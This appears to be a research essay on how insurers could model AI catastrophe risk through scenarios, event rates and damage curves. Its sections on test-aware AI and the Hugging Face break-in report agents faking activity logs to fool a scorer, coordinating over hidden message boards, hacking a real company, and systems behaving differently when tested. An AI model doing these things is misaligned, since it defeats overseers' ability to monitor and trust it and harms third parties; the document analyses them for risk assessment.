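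In the letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. The Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and studying whether AI trading agents would all react to a shock in the same way. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports had also published two "severe-but-plausible" cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. But the letter did not commit the Bank to a dedicated AI stress test. Rees (2026) reports in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* that, by October, AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but no decision had been made. The current exercise covers private markets and includes a fall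 in AI valuations.

Lloyd's of London, a market of separate insurers called syndicates, has used compulsory scenarios for years. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* covers windstorms, earthquakes, a UK flood, terrorism and cyber risks, with no separate entry for AI. Lloyd's began developing four new cyber scenarios in late 2025, according to its *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, and planned two trial rounds of data collection in 2026 while syndicates kept reporting the old ones. In a year of such work, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would have doubled about three times, so scenarios can lag behind the technology too. But they are easier to update than a claims record because the writer can change one assumption and recalculate.

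Lloyd's has also published scenarios with the Cambridge centre, in a planned series of nine. One is a cyber attack on financial firms that costs the world economy $3.5 trillion. Another is a pandemic, which Lloyd's (2024) estimates would cost between $7.3 trillion and $41.7 trillion over five years, depending on its severity. These are losses to the whole economy, so an insurer would still have to work out its own share. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* names other subjects in the series, but AI is not among them. The Lloyd's *Research methodology* describes the purpose of the series as creative thinking about plausible futures and keeps it separate from the compulsory scenarios.

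The closest work to an insurer's AI scenarios is a 2025 survey in which the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members for their opinions on 65 scenarios it had written, each about a line long. It received 144 responses, but only four scenarios had enough to analyse, and none had more than 19. Many underwriters found the questions hard because they rarely know whether a customer uses AI. Respondents also disagreed sharply in ways the average scores don't show. For example, the overall loss rating for an AI malfunction that causes downtime was "minor", but a quarter of respondents thought the loss could reach the full policy limit.

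The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) also published the full list of scenarios, with a few marked as removed. Two of the removed scenarios dealt with claims that add up across many liability or property policies, and these are the scenarios a catastrophe modeller would most want to see. As a next step, the association suggests detailed case studies with exact policy wordings and limits, which is close to what Trout and colleagues want.

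### From a faulty update to a range of losses

In one of the association's scenarios, AI gives a professional's clients bad advice and they lose money. The example below uses invented numbers to show how an insurer could make that scenario usable.

The trigger is an update to an AI tax assistant that 3,000 accountancy firms use. After the update, the assistant applies a tax relief that has expired. The insurer covers 600 of the firms, and each of them prepares ten returns a week that the error could affect. Clients can claim for penalties, interest and the cost of filing again, but the unpaid tax isn't a loss because they owed it anyway.

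Each firm's policy has a $20,000 deductible and pays at most $500,000. The insurer has bought reinsurance that pays up to $150 million once its losses from one event pass $50 million. The range exists because the insurer doesn't know how long the error lasts, how many faulty returns get past the accountants, or what each one costs.

| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks until someone notices | 2 | 6 | 20 |
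| Share of affected returns that go out wrong | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of each faulty return | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Loss per firm | $24,000 | $150,000 | $840,000 |
| Insurer pays per firm | $4,000 | $130,000 | $500,000 |
| Insurer's loss before reinsurance | $2.4 million | $78 million | $300 million |
| After reinsurance, if this is one event | $2.4 million | $50 million | $150 million |
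| After reinsurance, if this is 600 events | $2.4 million | $78 million | $300 million |

The last two rows differ because of how the reinsurance contract defines an event. If the contract treats the faulty update as the event, the reinsurer pays $150 million in the long case. If it treats each accountant's negligence as a separate event, every event falls far below $50 million and the reinsurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies specify what joins separate claims, and the reinsurance contract here needs to specify this too.

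### Decisions that don't need a probability

The insurer's board can compare these losses with what the company can afford. For most of its disaster scenarios, Lloyd's caps a syndicate's loss before reinsurance at 80% of its required capital plus expected profit, and its loss after reinsurance at 30% of the same total (*2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk*, 2026). If that total is $400 million for the insurer, its caps are $320 million and $120 million. In the long case, its loss is $300 million before reinsurance, which is within the first cap, and $150 million after reinsurance, which exceeds the second.

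The board could buy another $30 million of reinsurance or cut the number of firms it covers from 600 to 540. If the reinsurer would treat the claims as 600 separate events, the board would have to cut the number to 240, so it should probably fix the wording of the reinsurance contract first. The board can make these decisions without knowing whether the event happens every ten years or every thousand.

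The board does need to believe that the error could last 20 weeks. "Severe but plausible" is a rough judgement of probability, and a board that dislikes the result can decide that ten weeks is more plausible.

A supervisor can use scenarios to estimate the loss across a whole market, which no single board can do. Lloyd's does this by adding up the losses that every syndicate reports for the same event. Each syndicate must also choose two scenarios of its own, for its largest accumulations outside the standard list, and Lloyd's now requires a description of each. A syndicate could already use one of these to report an AI event, but Lloyd's can't add up scenarios that differ from one syndicate to the next, and the caps apply to self-chosen scenarios only for syndicates that use Lloyd's standard capital model. These limits are a good argument for making at least one AI scenario compulsory.

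### The trouble with asking for a 1-in-100 loss

A scenario alone isn't enough to calculate the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250-year losses on Trout and colleagues' list, because they also depend on how often the event occurs. Suppose serious errors in the tax assistant occur once every ten years and a tenth of them last 20 weeks. A 20-week error then has a return period of 100 years. If serious errors occur only once every 50 years, the return period is 500 years, even though the trigger, the victims and the $300 million loss are the same.

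Even a known rate wouldn't be enough to calculate an insurer's 1-in-100 loss, which also depends on its other risks, such as hurricanes. Trout and colleagues might instead mean the worst 1% of outcomes once the event has occurred. Estimating those requires a range of severities but no rate. Such losses are also much rarer. If the event happens once every 50 years on average, the worst 1% of outcomes have a return period of 5,000 years.

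Lloyd's faces the same difficulty and keeps the two kinds of number apart. It asks syndicates for their losses in each scenario, and separately for their 1-in-200 loss from all non-natural catastrophes. It expects the two to be consistent, so someone at each syndicate has to judge how likely the scenarios are. Trout and colleagues' list makes most sense as two stages, with the scenarios first and the rates added later by people who will have to defend them.

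### Prices, priorities and missing events

Some decisions, such as what premium to charge, can't wait for the second stage. If the middle case happens once a century, the insurer needs $1,300 a year from each of the 600 firms to cover the $78 million it expects to lose each time. If the case happens once a decade, the insurer needs $13,000 a year from each. The scenario doesn't show which frequency is right, and a firm willing to pay $1,300 might well refuse to pay $13,000.

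Scenarios can also mislead an insurer about where to spend money on prevention. Suppose one measure would cut the loss from the tax error by $50 million, and another would cut the loss from a chatbot failure by $20 million. The first saves more per event, but if the tax error happens once a century and the chatbot failure once a decade, the first saves $500,000 a year on average and the second $2 million. Two measures against the same event are easier to compare if neither changes how often it happens, because the unknown rate then multiplies both savings equally.

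The harder problem is that a set of scenarios can omit events nobody thought of. An insurer that survives five scenarios still doesn't know whether it would survive a sixth, and the entries the market association removed show how easily important scenarios can be lost. A probabilistic model can also omit events, but it can include a leak term to account for unknown causes.

### Can a wrong probability be worse than none?

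Defenders of scenarios can reasonably reply that a bad probability can remove protection that a scenario alone would have given. Suppose a modeller decides that the long case is a 1-in-1,000 event. It would then barely change the insurer's 1-in-200 loss, which determines its capital, and the board might stop worrying about it. If the true figure is 1 in 50, the insurer is badly short of capital. Had the modeller assigned no probability, the 30% cap would still have forced the insurer to act. In Reinsurance News, Rachel Turk of Lloyd's calls for caution in cyber insurance because catastrophe assumptions without a loss history are "widely open to interpretation".

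This reply works for limits on exposure but less well for capital and prices. An insurer with no AI events in its capital model has in effect given them a probability of zero, which is also wrong. Trout and colleagues themselves provide a counterexample to waiting for data. They note that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very few to learn from, and credit this partly to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. Reactors changed much more slowly than AI, but the example suggests expert judgement can sometimes produce a usable rate.

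For now, an insurer could use the scenario to set its limits and test its prices against a range of rates. In the tax example, the reinsurance decision is the same at 1% and at 10% a year, but the premium changes tenfold. If the insurer can't rule out the higher rate and its customers won't pay the higher premium, it should exclude the shared error or cap its total payout. Trout and colleagues describe a market that already relies on exclusions and on limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

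## Can an adaptive hazard with no loss history be given event rates?

An insurer can set its limits with scenarios alone, but it needs a yearly event rate to set premiums and capital. The case against giving a rate combines three problems that need different remedies. First, the hazard is growing, so past data becomes less useful. Second, the hazard responds to defences, unlike a hurricane. Third, no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a modeller has to learn about the worst events from smaller or different ones.

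### What a clean record is worth

Suppose no AI catastrophe has occurred in *n* years. If the yearly rate has always been *r*, the chance of this is e^(−*rn*). That chance drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the record rules out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This upper limit would be 0.06 a year after fifty years without a catastrophe, but it is 0.75 a year after only four, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out.

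Growth makes the record weaker still. If the rate doubles every *T* years, it was half of today's rate *T* years ago, a quarter of it 2*T* years ago, and so on. Adding up the whole past gives its worth in years at today's rate:

∫₀^∞ 2^(−*t*/*T*) d*t* = *T* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*T*

The upper bound on today's rate is then 3 / (1.44*T*) events a year, where *T* is the doubling time in years. If the rate doubles every six months, the entire event-free history is equivalent to about 0.7 years at today's rate, and the bound is about 4 events a year. The table applies the same calculation to four years without an event. The doubling times are illustrations, not estimates.

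| Rate doubles every | Four clean years count as | Upper bound on today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 2 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 a year |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 2.2 a year |
| 6 months | 0.7 years | 4.2 a year |
| 3.6 months | 0.4 years | 6.9 a year |

These bounds are not forecasts, since a true rate of one in a thousand years fits the same record equally well. Suppose a modeller gives even odds to today's rate being 0.01 a year or 1 a year. If the rate has been constant, four years without an event should cut the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 2%. If the rate has been doubling every six months, they should cut it only to 33%, so most of the modeller's answer still comes from the initial guess.

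The event rate also keeps growing after the insurer sells the policy. If the rate doubles every six months, the next 12 months contain as much risk as 2.2 years at today's rate, and three times as much as the entire past. If the insurer based its premiums on the first day's rate, they would cover less than half of the expected claims.

### Task length is not an event rate

Trout and colleagues' figure for how fast AI agents are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do a task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

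METR's time horizon trend holds up well for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

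Moving from there to the bottom row of the table would still be a mistake, because METR's horizon covers mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. AI is improving less clearly at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures from inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

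The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This leaves little reason to expect equal multiples of task length to be equal steps in danger.

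Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. An event rate could stay flat through several doublings in capability, then jump once AI can complete the one step that had been stopping people.

Suppose the rate of catastrophes doubles with each tenfold increase in task length. At METR's pace a tenfold increase takes about 12 months, so the rate would double once a year and the upper bound would be 2.2 instead of 6.9. Nobody has measured how the catastrophe rate depends on task length, and capability may not grow steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If growth is speeding up, past years are even weaker evidence about the current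 rate than the table suggests.

### Attackers who pick another target

Terrorism models show one way to handle an adaptive hazard. Modellers can estimate the overall rate of attacks, then divide it among possible targets according to how attractive each one is to attackers. Attractiveness depends on what attackers would gain and how likely they are to succeed, so better security at one target shifts some attacks to others.

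In an invented example of AI-assisted crime, criminals launch 0.3 major campaigns a year and choose between banks, hospitals and law firms. The prizes are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and a campaign against any of the three has a 50% chance of success. The banks then improve their defences, which cuts the chance of success against them to 10%.

| Target | Campaigns a year before | Campaigns a year after |
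|---|---|---|
| Banks | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Hospitals | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Law firms | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The banks' spending cuts successful campaigns by only 13%, compared with 40% if criminals never switched targets. The switching also raises a hospital insurer's event rate by two thirds, although no hospital has changed anything. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this effect as a reason why insurers struggle to reduce losses from crime.

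This method assumes that attackers have to choose between targets, and AI weakens that assumption. A terrorist cell can carry out only a few attacks, but software can try every target at once. The criminal behind the FortiGate break-ins needed only devices with weak passwords, whoever owned them. For attacks like that, the total of 0.3 matters most, and better defences at the banks may prevent attacks without diverting them to other targets.

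Insurance can alter an adaptive hazard, whereas it has no effect on hurricanes. Ransomware, for example, may become more profitable when victims have insurers to pay the ransom. Trout gives kidnapping as another example, where anecdotal evidence suggests that banning ransom insurance reduced kidnappings. A model of AI-assisted extortion should therefore let the event rate depend on how much cover insurers sell.

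Attackers and defenders adapting to each other can also make losses come in waves. A new AI model lets attackers find flaws faster, losses climb until companies repair their systems, and then the next model arrives. Suppose one year in six is bad and averages five events, while the other years average 0.2. The long-run average is then one event a year. A catastrophe model with that constant rate would put the chance of four or more events in a year at 2%, but the true chance is about 12%. It would get the average annual loss right, but years with four or more events would come about six times as often as the insurer expected.

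### AI systems that behave differently when tested

An AI system can respond to being inspected, unlike a roof, which behaves the same way in a storm whether or not a building inspector has visited. This is a harder problem than criminals who switch targets. Touzet and colleagues warn that an AI system's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere.

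The effect on a rate is easy to calculate if one knows how often the system recognises a test. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials and sees no dangerous action. By the same reasoning as before, the rate is probably below 0.1% per task. But if the system recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 trials are evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 1%. In practice nobody knows what share of trials the system recognises, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't reveal it.

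A modeller who set an event rate by counting suspicious log entries from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been relying on logs that the agents could alter. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found clear interest in tampering with those records in at least 20% of the agents studied. About 7% managed to fake entries, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The faked entries that the investigators noticed were small trials aimed at the scorer, not at people.

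### Rates borrowed from outages and small incidents

A modeller can estimate the rate of an event that has never happened from the record of similar events. This works best for outages. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) cites actuarial work that already treats cloud downtime as a random variable. Suppose that three cloud companies had a total of four day-long outages in ten years, or 0.13 per company per year. Three AI providers with the same reliability would have 0.4 a year in total. The modeller should then add causes that cloud companies rarely face, such as a government order to withdraw a model, and remove AI outages that begin with a cloud failure already in the catalogue. The resulting rate might be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is tolerable for a new peril.

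Other analogues are more useful for estimating the size of losses than their frequency. Trout and colleagues compare a failure in the AI supply chain with the CrowdStrike outage, which they say cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. For larger disasters they use the September 11 attacks, at roughly $150 billion, and the Covid-19 pandemic, at $20 trillion. Those figures suggest what an AI-enabled attack or pandemic could cost, but past attackers didn't have AI, so the frequency of their attacks is a weak guide to how often AI-enabled attacks will succeed.

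Small AI incidents are more directly relevant. Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they divided an index of AI incidents by an index of AI usage. The incident index averages four series: a public database of AI incidents, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index averages five: Gemini users, ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which has double weight. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist.

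By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% since 2023. If any single data series is removed, the ratio still falls, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. Removing both the incident database and the lawsuits eliminates the fall, although Trout and colleagues attribute that mostly to gaps in the companies' 2023 data.

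It is believable that AI incidents have fallen relative to use, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of data. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only about 12% in the one year with data. Each source is biased. Journalists report more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer when it becomes routine. Companies that look harder for misuse find more of it, and their counts include harm they prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers as well as on harm. Businesses rarely publicise their own failures. Trout and colleagues describe the result as directional, with three yearly data points and no information about the size of the losses.

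A catastrophe modeller also has to multiply the rate of incidents per use by total usage, because an insurer covering all users cares about the total number of incidents. Total AI incidents nearly quadrupled in two years, doubling about once a year, while usage grew even faster. If catastrophes grew in step with these small incidents, the third row of the earlier table would apply. That's a big assumption, since most of the incidents are things like banned accounts and disputed copyrights. Trout and colleagues also see the worst incidents becoming more severe even as the rate per use falls.

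Usage data would not have included the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove it was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a near miss

A near miss is an event that completes some of the steps toward a catastrophe and then stops. Modellers can learn more from a near miss than from a clean record, because it can show which steps are easy. The break-in is the best-documented AI example, and it involved far more than the one agent that early accounts described.

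OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test, supposedly isolated from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the rest.

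| Date in July | What the agents did | What it might have led to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Found a way to message each other | Agents at many companies acting on the same bad idea |
| From 9 | Developed ways to fake their activity logs | Operators missing the damage for weeks |
| 10 | Found working Hugging Face login details on the open internet | A break-in at a hospital or payment company whose details had leaked |
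| 11 | Ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Tampering with AI models that thousands of companies download |
| 12–13 | Mostly stopped when their runs ended, before Hugging Face cut off access | Further spread, if the runs had lasted longer |

The right-hand column is speculation. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse, and they found that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce a passing answer for every task, but they held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found it. Hundreds of them therefore attacked a real company to learn about this check.

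A modeller can still use the steps as an event tree. Suppose that break-ins of this kind happen once a year, one in ten reaches files that many companies download, and one in five of those stays hidden long enough to cause billions of dollars of damage. The catastrophe then has a rate of 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year, or a return period of 50 years. But even if this was the only such break-in in 2026, one event in a year is consistent with any rate from about 0.025 to 5.6 a year. With the other two numbers held fixed, the return period could be anywhere from about 9 to 2,000 years. Those two numbers are also open to question, since a panel of experts would have to supply them.

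In the event catalogue, the attack is one event with one cause, so counting the 700 agents as 700 observations would wrongly narrow that range. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, over 90% soon joined the attack, because they had the same information and the same inclination to help each other. The 90% is still useful because it suggests that similar agents in contact with each other may all go wrong together.

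Near misses are also counted only if somebody notices them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite. A count of one is therefore probably too low for the early stages. It may also be too high for the future, because OpenAI investigated to change its safeguards, and the same route should now be harder to follow.

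### The reply from nuclear insurance

Nuclear insurers faced the same objection in the 1970s. They put the chance of an accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor operates, while the 1975 reactor safety study put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout reports that a 1992 study found the insurers closer. Their estimate was less detailed than the official one but much more accurate. This gives some reason to think that AI can be rated with few data, and that having many steps does not necessarily make a causal model reliable.

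*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that AI's risks look about as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power when it was new. The comparison is good on that point, and AI developers have the advantage of learning faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for AI agents and about 50 years for nuclear plants.

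The comparison with reactors fails because experience with AI agents doesn't accumulate in the same way. A hundred reactors produce 1,000 reactor-years in a decade. An accident rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would lead to two or three accidents in that time, and a rate of 1 in 20,000 would most likely lead to none. The record can distinguish between these rates because a reactor in its tenth year is much the same machine as in its first. A thousand years of work by AI agents from 2024 is much weaker evidence about agents from 2026, which do longer tasks with more access to other systems.

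AI also lacks the component failure rates that nuclear engineers can look up. Unlike a reactor, an AI system may try to pass its inspection. Attackers may also study its safety systems, whereas most reactor accidents involve no such opponent. The comparison is therefore strongest for accidental failures at a few large AI providers, where an insurer could send specialists to examine testing, backups and access controls, and weakest for attacks and for agents that hide what they do.

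Trout reviews how insurers priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, cyber attacks and terrorism, and concludes that they do fairly well with risks they have identified, even when the numbers are uncertain. The ruinous losses came from risks that nobody had considered, such as terrorism on the scale of September 11 and long pandemic lockdowns, and insurers adjusted their prices and models only afterwards. A rough rate for a named AI event is therefore worth having.

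### Evidence that would settle the dispute

It would take centuries of counting catastrophes to tell a 1-in-100-year event from a 1-in-1,000-year event, even if the rate stayed constant. But anyone who claims to know the rate of rare events should also be able to forecast smaller events of the same kind, which happen often enough to check the forecasts.

Suppose two modellers each forecast ten kinds of lesser event every quarter, such as an eight-hour outage at an AI provider or an agent breaking into another company. One gives each event a 20% chance and the other gives it 5%. After a year each has made 40 forecasts, and the first expects eight events while the second expects two. If the events are mostly independent, the actual number will usually show who was closer. The insurer could then give more weight to that modeller's rates, although it would still not have tested whether accuracy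 on small events carries over to catastrophes.

Forecasters have to agree on the measurement beforehand. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The next leading model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published that March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours isn't strictly comparable with the original forecast, though it looks close, because METR had added longer and harder tasks in between. The 12-hour estimate was also uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. An event forecast should use a measure that changes less, such as hours of lost service or the number of companies that an attack reaches.

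Modellers should also publish a new set of rates after each major AI release and keep the old ones. If they give 90% ranges for the number of break-ins in the next quarter, about 18 of every 20 ranges should contain the actual number. Rates that jump tenfold with every release may be a modeller's honest estimates, but an insurer can't use them to price a policy that lasts a year. It would have to sell shorter policies or keep the right to change the price.

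Such a series could also be used to test the link between capability and harm. At METR's pace, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. If the number of smaller break-ins and outages stays level over that year, after adjusting for how many people use AI and how well companies report incidents, the faster doubling times in the table become hard to defend for those events. If the number doubles with each new generation of models, an insurer should give its clean record almost no weight. Neither result would be much evidence about an engineered pandemic, because there are few smaller events of that kind to count.

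## What would intensity and damage curves mean for AI?

Even a perfectly accurate event rate would only show how often something goes wrong. To estimate the loss from an event, a modeller also needs an intensity measure, such as the wind speed at a house, and a vulnerability function. AI has no single equivalent of wind speed, so each kind of event would need its own intensity measure.

Wind speed works well as a measure of intensity for three reasons. Weather stations can record it. It has a value at every house, so a model can treat two streets differently. And once an engineer knows the wind speed at a house, knowing which storm produced it hardly improves the damage estimate. Earthquake engineers call this last property sufficiency. It lets modellers use damage from past storms to predict damage from storms that have never happened, instead of needing a separate curve for each storm.

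The damage curve also has to stay accurate over time. A house changes little in ten years, but a company can take just an afternoon to give an AI agent the power to make payments.

### Five candidates

The table shows one possible intensity measure for each kind of event. The verdicts on these measures and the shapes of the damage curves are judgements, because nobody has published damage curves for these events.

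| Event | Intensity measure | Can anyone observe it? | Does each victim have a value? | Does the cause still matter? | Likely damage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | Hours without service | Yes, quickly | Yes | A little | Flat at first, then roughly linear |
| Shared error | Wrong decisions × value per decision | Only after an audit | Yes | Somewhat | Linear, with jumps |
| Attack | Attacker's capability against the victim's defences | Mostly in tests | Yes, if someone has assessed the defences | Yes, because motives differ | S-shaped, sometimes almost a step |
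| Misbehaving agent | Permissions the agent holds | Yes, from its settings | Yes | Yes, a lot | Steps, and sometimes self-amplifying |
| Released pathogen | Infections | Yes, after a delay | Yes, for each region | A little, for a known disease | Linear until hospitals fill, then steeper |

Hours without service is the intensity measure closest to wind speed. An hour's outage often costs a company little because staff can catch up, but after that the loss grows roughly in proportion to time, and perhaps faster once customers leave. A spare supplier, or staff who can still do the work by hand, delays the losses. The cause of the outage matters mainly at the extremes. A company that expects its AI model back tomorrow can wait, but if a government has withdrawn the model for good, the company has to rebuild its product on another one.

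The available figures aren't yet enough to estimate this curve. Rosanes reports that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. That is a total for all the victims, but estimating the curve requires the hours of outage and losses for each company.

The number of wrong decisions multiplied by the value per decision is a loss, not an intensity. The wind speed at a house doesn't depend on what the house is worth. A better intensity would be the share of decisions that are wrong, with the number and value of decisions kept in the exposure database.

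Suppose a lender's AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and each wrong one costs $500. If 2% are wrong, the loss is $100,000, and if 20% are wrong it is $1 million, so the damage curve is a straight line. Now suppose human reviewers can find and correct up to 160 wrong decisions a month. At a 2% error rate, 40 errors remain and cost $20,000. At 20%, 1,840 remain and cost $920,000. A tenfold rise in the error rate now raises the loss 46-fold. Review prevents 80% of the loss at the lower rate but only 8% at the higher rate, and a catastrophe modeller is concerned only with high error rates.

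The slope also depends on whether a decision can be reversed. The lender can refund an overcharged customer, but a hospital can't undo a delay in treating a patient who has died. The cause of the errors matters too, because 200 random errors might lead to 200 refunds, while 200 errors against one ethnic group could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which would put a jump in the curve.

An agent's permissions are easy to look up, but they describe what it could do, not what it did. They belong with exposure, like the value of the things within its reach. A better intensity measure would be the amount of money, data or equipment the agent changed, if the logs are trustworthy. Damage would still rise in steps with the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read files can leak them, one that can write can also destroy them, and one that can grant permissions or start other agents can extend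 its own reach. Backups and delays on large payments reduce the damage at the higher steps.

The number of infections works reasonably well as a measure of intensity for a known disease, although the model also needs the disease's fatality rate, which nobody knows in advance for an engineered pathogen. The way infections cause more infections belongs in the footprint, but the damage curve can also steepen when hospitals run out of beds. Suppose a region has 1,000 hospital beds, and 5% of infected people need one at the same time. Of those, 10% die if they get a bed and half die if they don't. With 10,000 infections, 500 people need beds and 50 die. With 40,000, 2,000 need beds and 600 die, so four times the infections bring 12 times the deaths.

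### A cyber range as a wind tunnel

Engineers get some of their wind curves from laboratory tests, and AI evaluators run a great many tests. The attack row of the table is where these might be most useful. The simplest S-shaped curve for the chance that an attack succeeds is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *c* is the attacker's capability, *d* is the strength of the defence on the same scale, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. When *c* equals *d*, the chance is 50%. Better defences raise *d*, which moves the curve to the right.

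*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports how OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range the institute has built. A cyber range is a simulated company network that an AI system tries to break into. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The network was a serious obstacle. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the AI to find. The two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

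Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team matters more to an insurer than the lack of safeguards. A criminal might steal a model or remove its safeguards, but the insurer's larger customers do have people watching for alarms. Its smaller customers may not, and their networks are probably weaker than Zero Energy.

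### From none to all

A jump from no successes to only successes is alarming, but a modeller can learn little from it about the shape of the curve. If GPT-5.6 Sol has a capability of 0 and GPT-6 Astra has a capability of 1, two equally steep curves (*k* = 20) could both fit the results, one with the network's defence at 0.3 and the other with it at 0.7.

| AI model | Capability | Chance of success if *d* = 0.3 | Chance of success if *d* = 0.7 |
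|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| A hypothetical model in between | 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Both curves fit the results almost perfectly, but they give completely different predictions for the model in between. Making the curves steeper improves the fit further, so fitting software will keep raising *k* without limit. The fitted curve becomes a vertical step, and the results don't determine where that step should be.

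The true jump may also be smaller than it looks. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ten attempts, its true rate could be as high as 26%. All of the runs also attacked the same network, so they are good evidence about Zero Energy but weak evidence about other networks.

Scoring partial progress helps a modeller anticipate full success. The Last Ones, an earlier range, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A modeller who had counted steps would have seen success coming, rather than a sudden jump from zero to 30% in the rate of full success. Partial progress is harder to score on Zero Energy,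 because a network with no planted route has no obvious list of steps.

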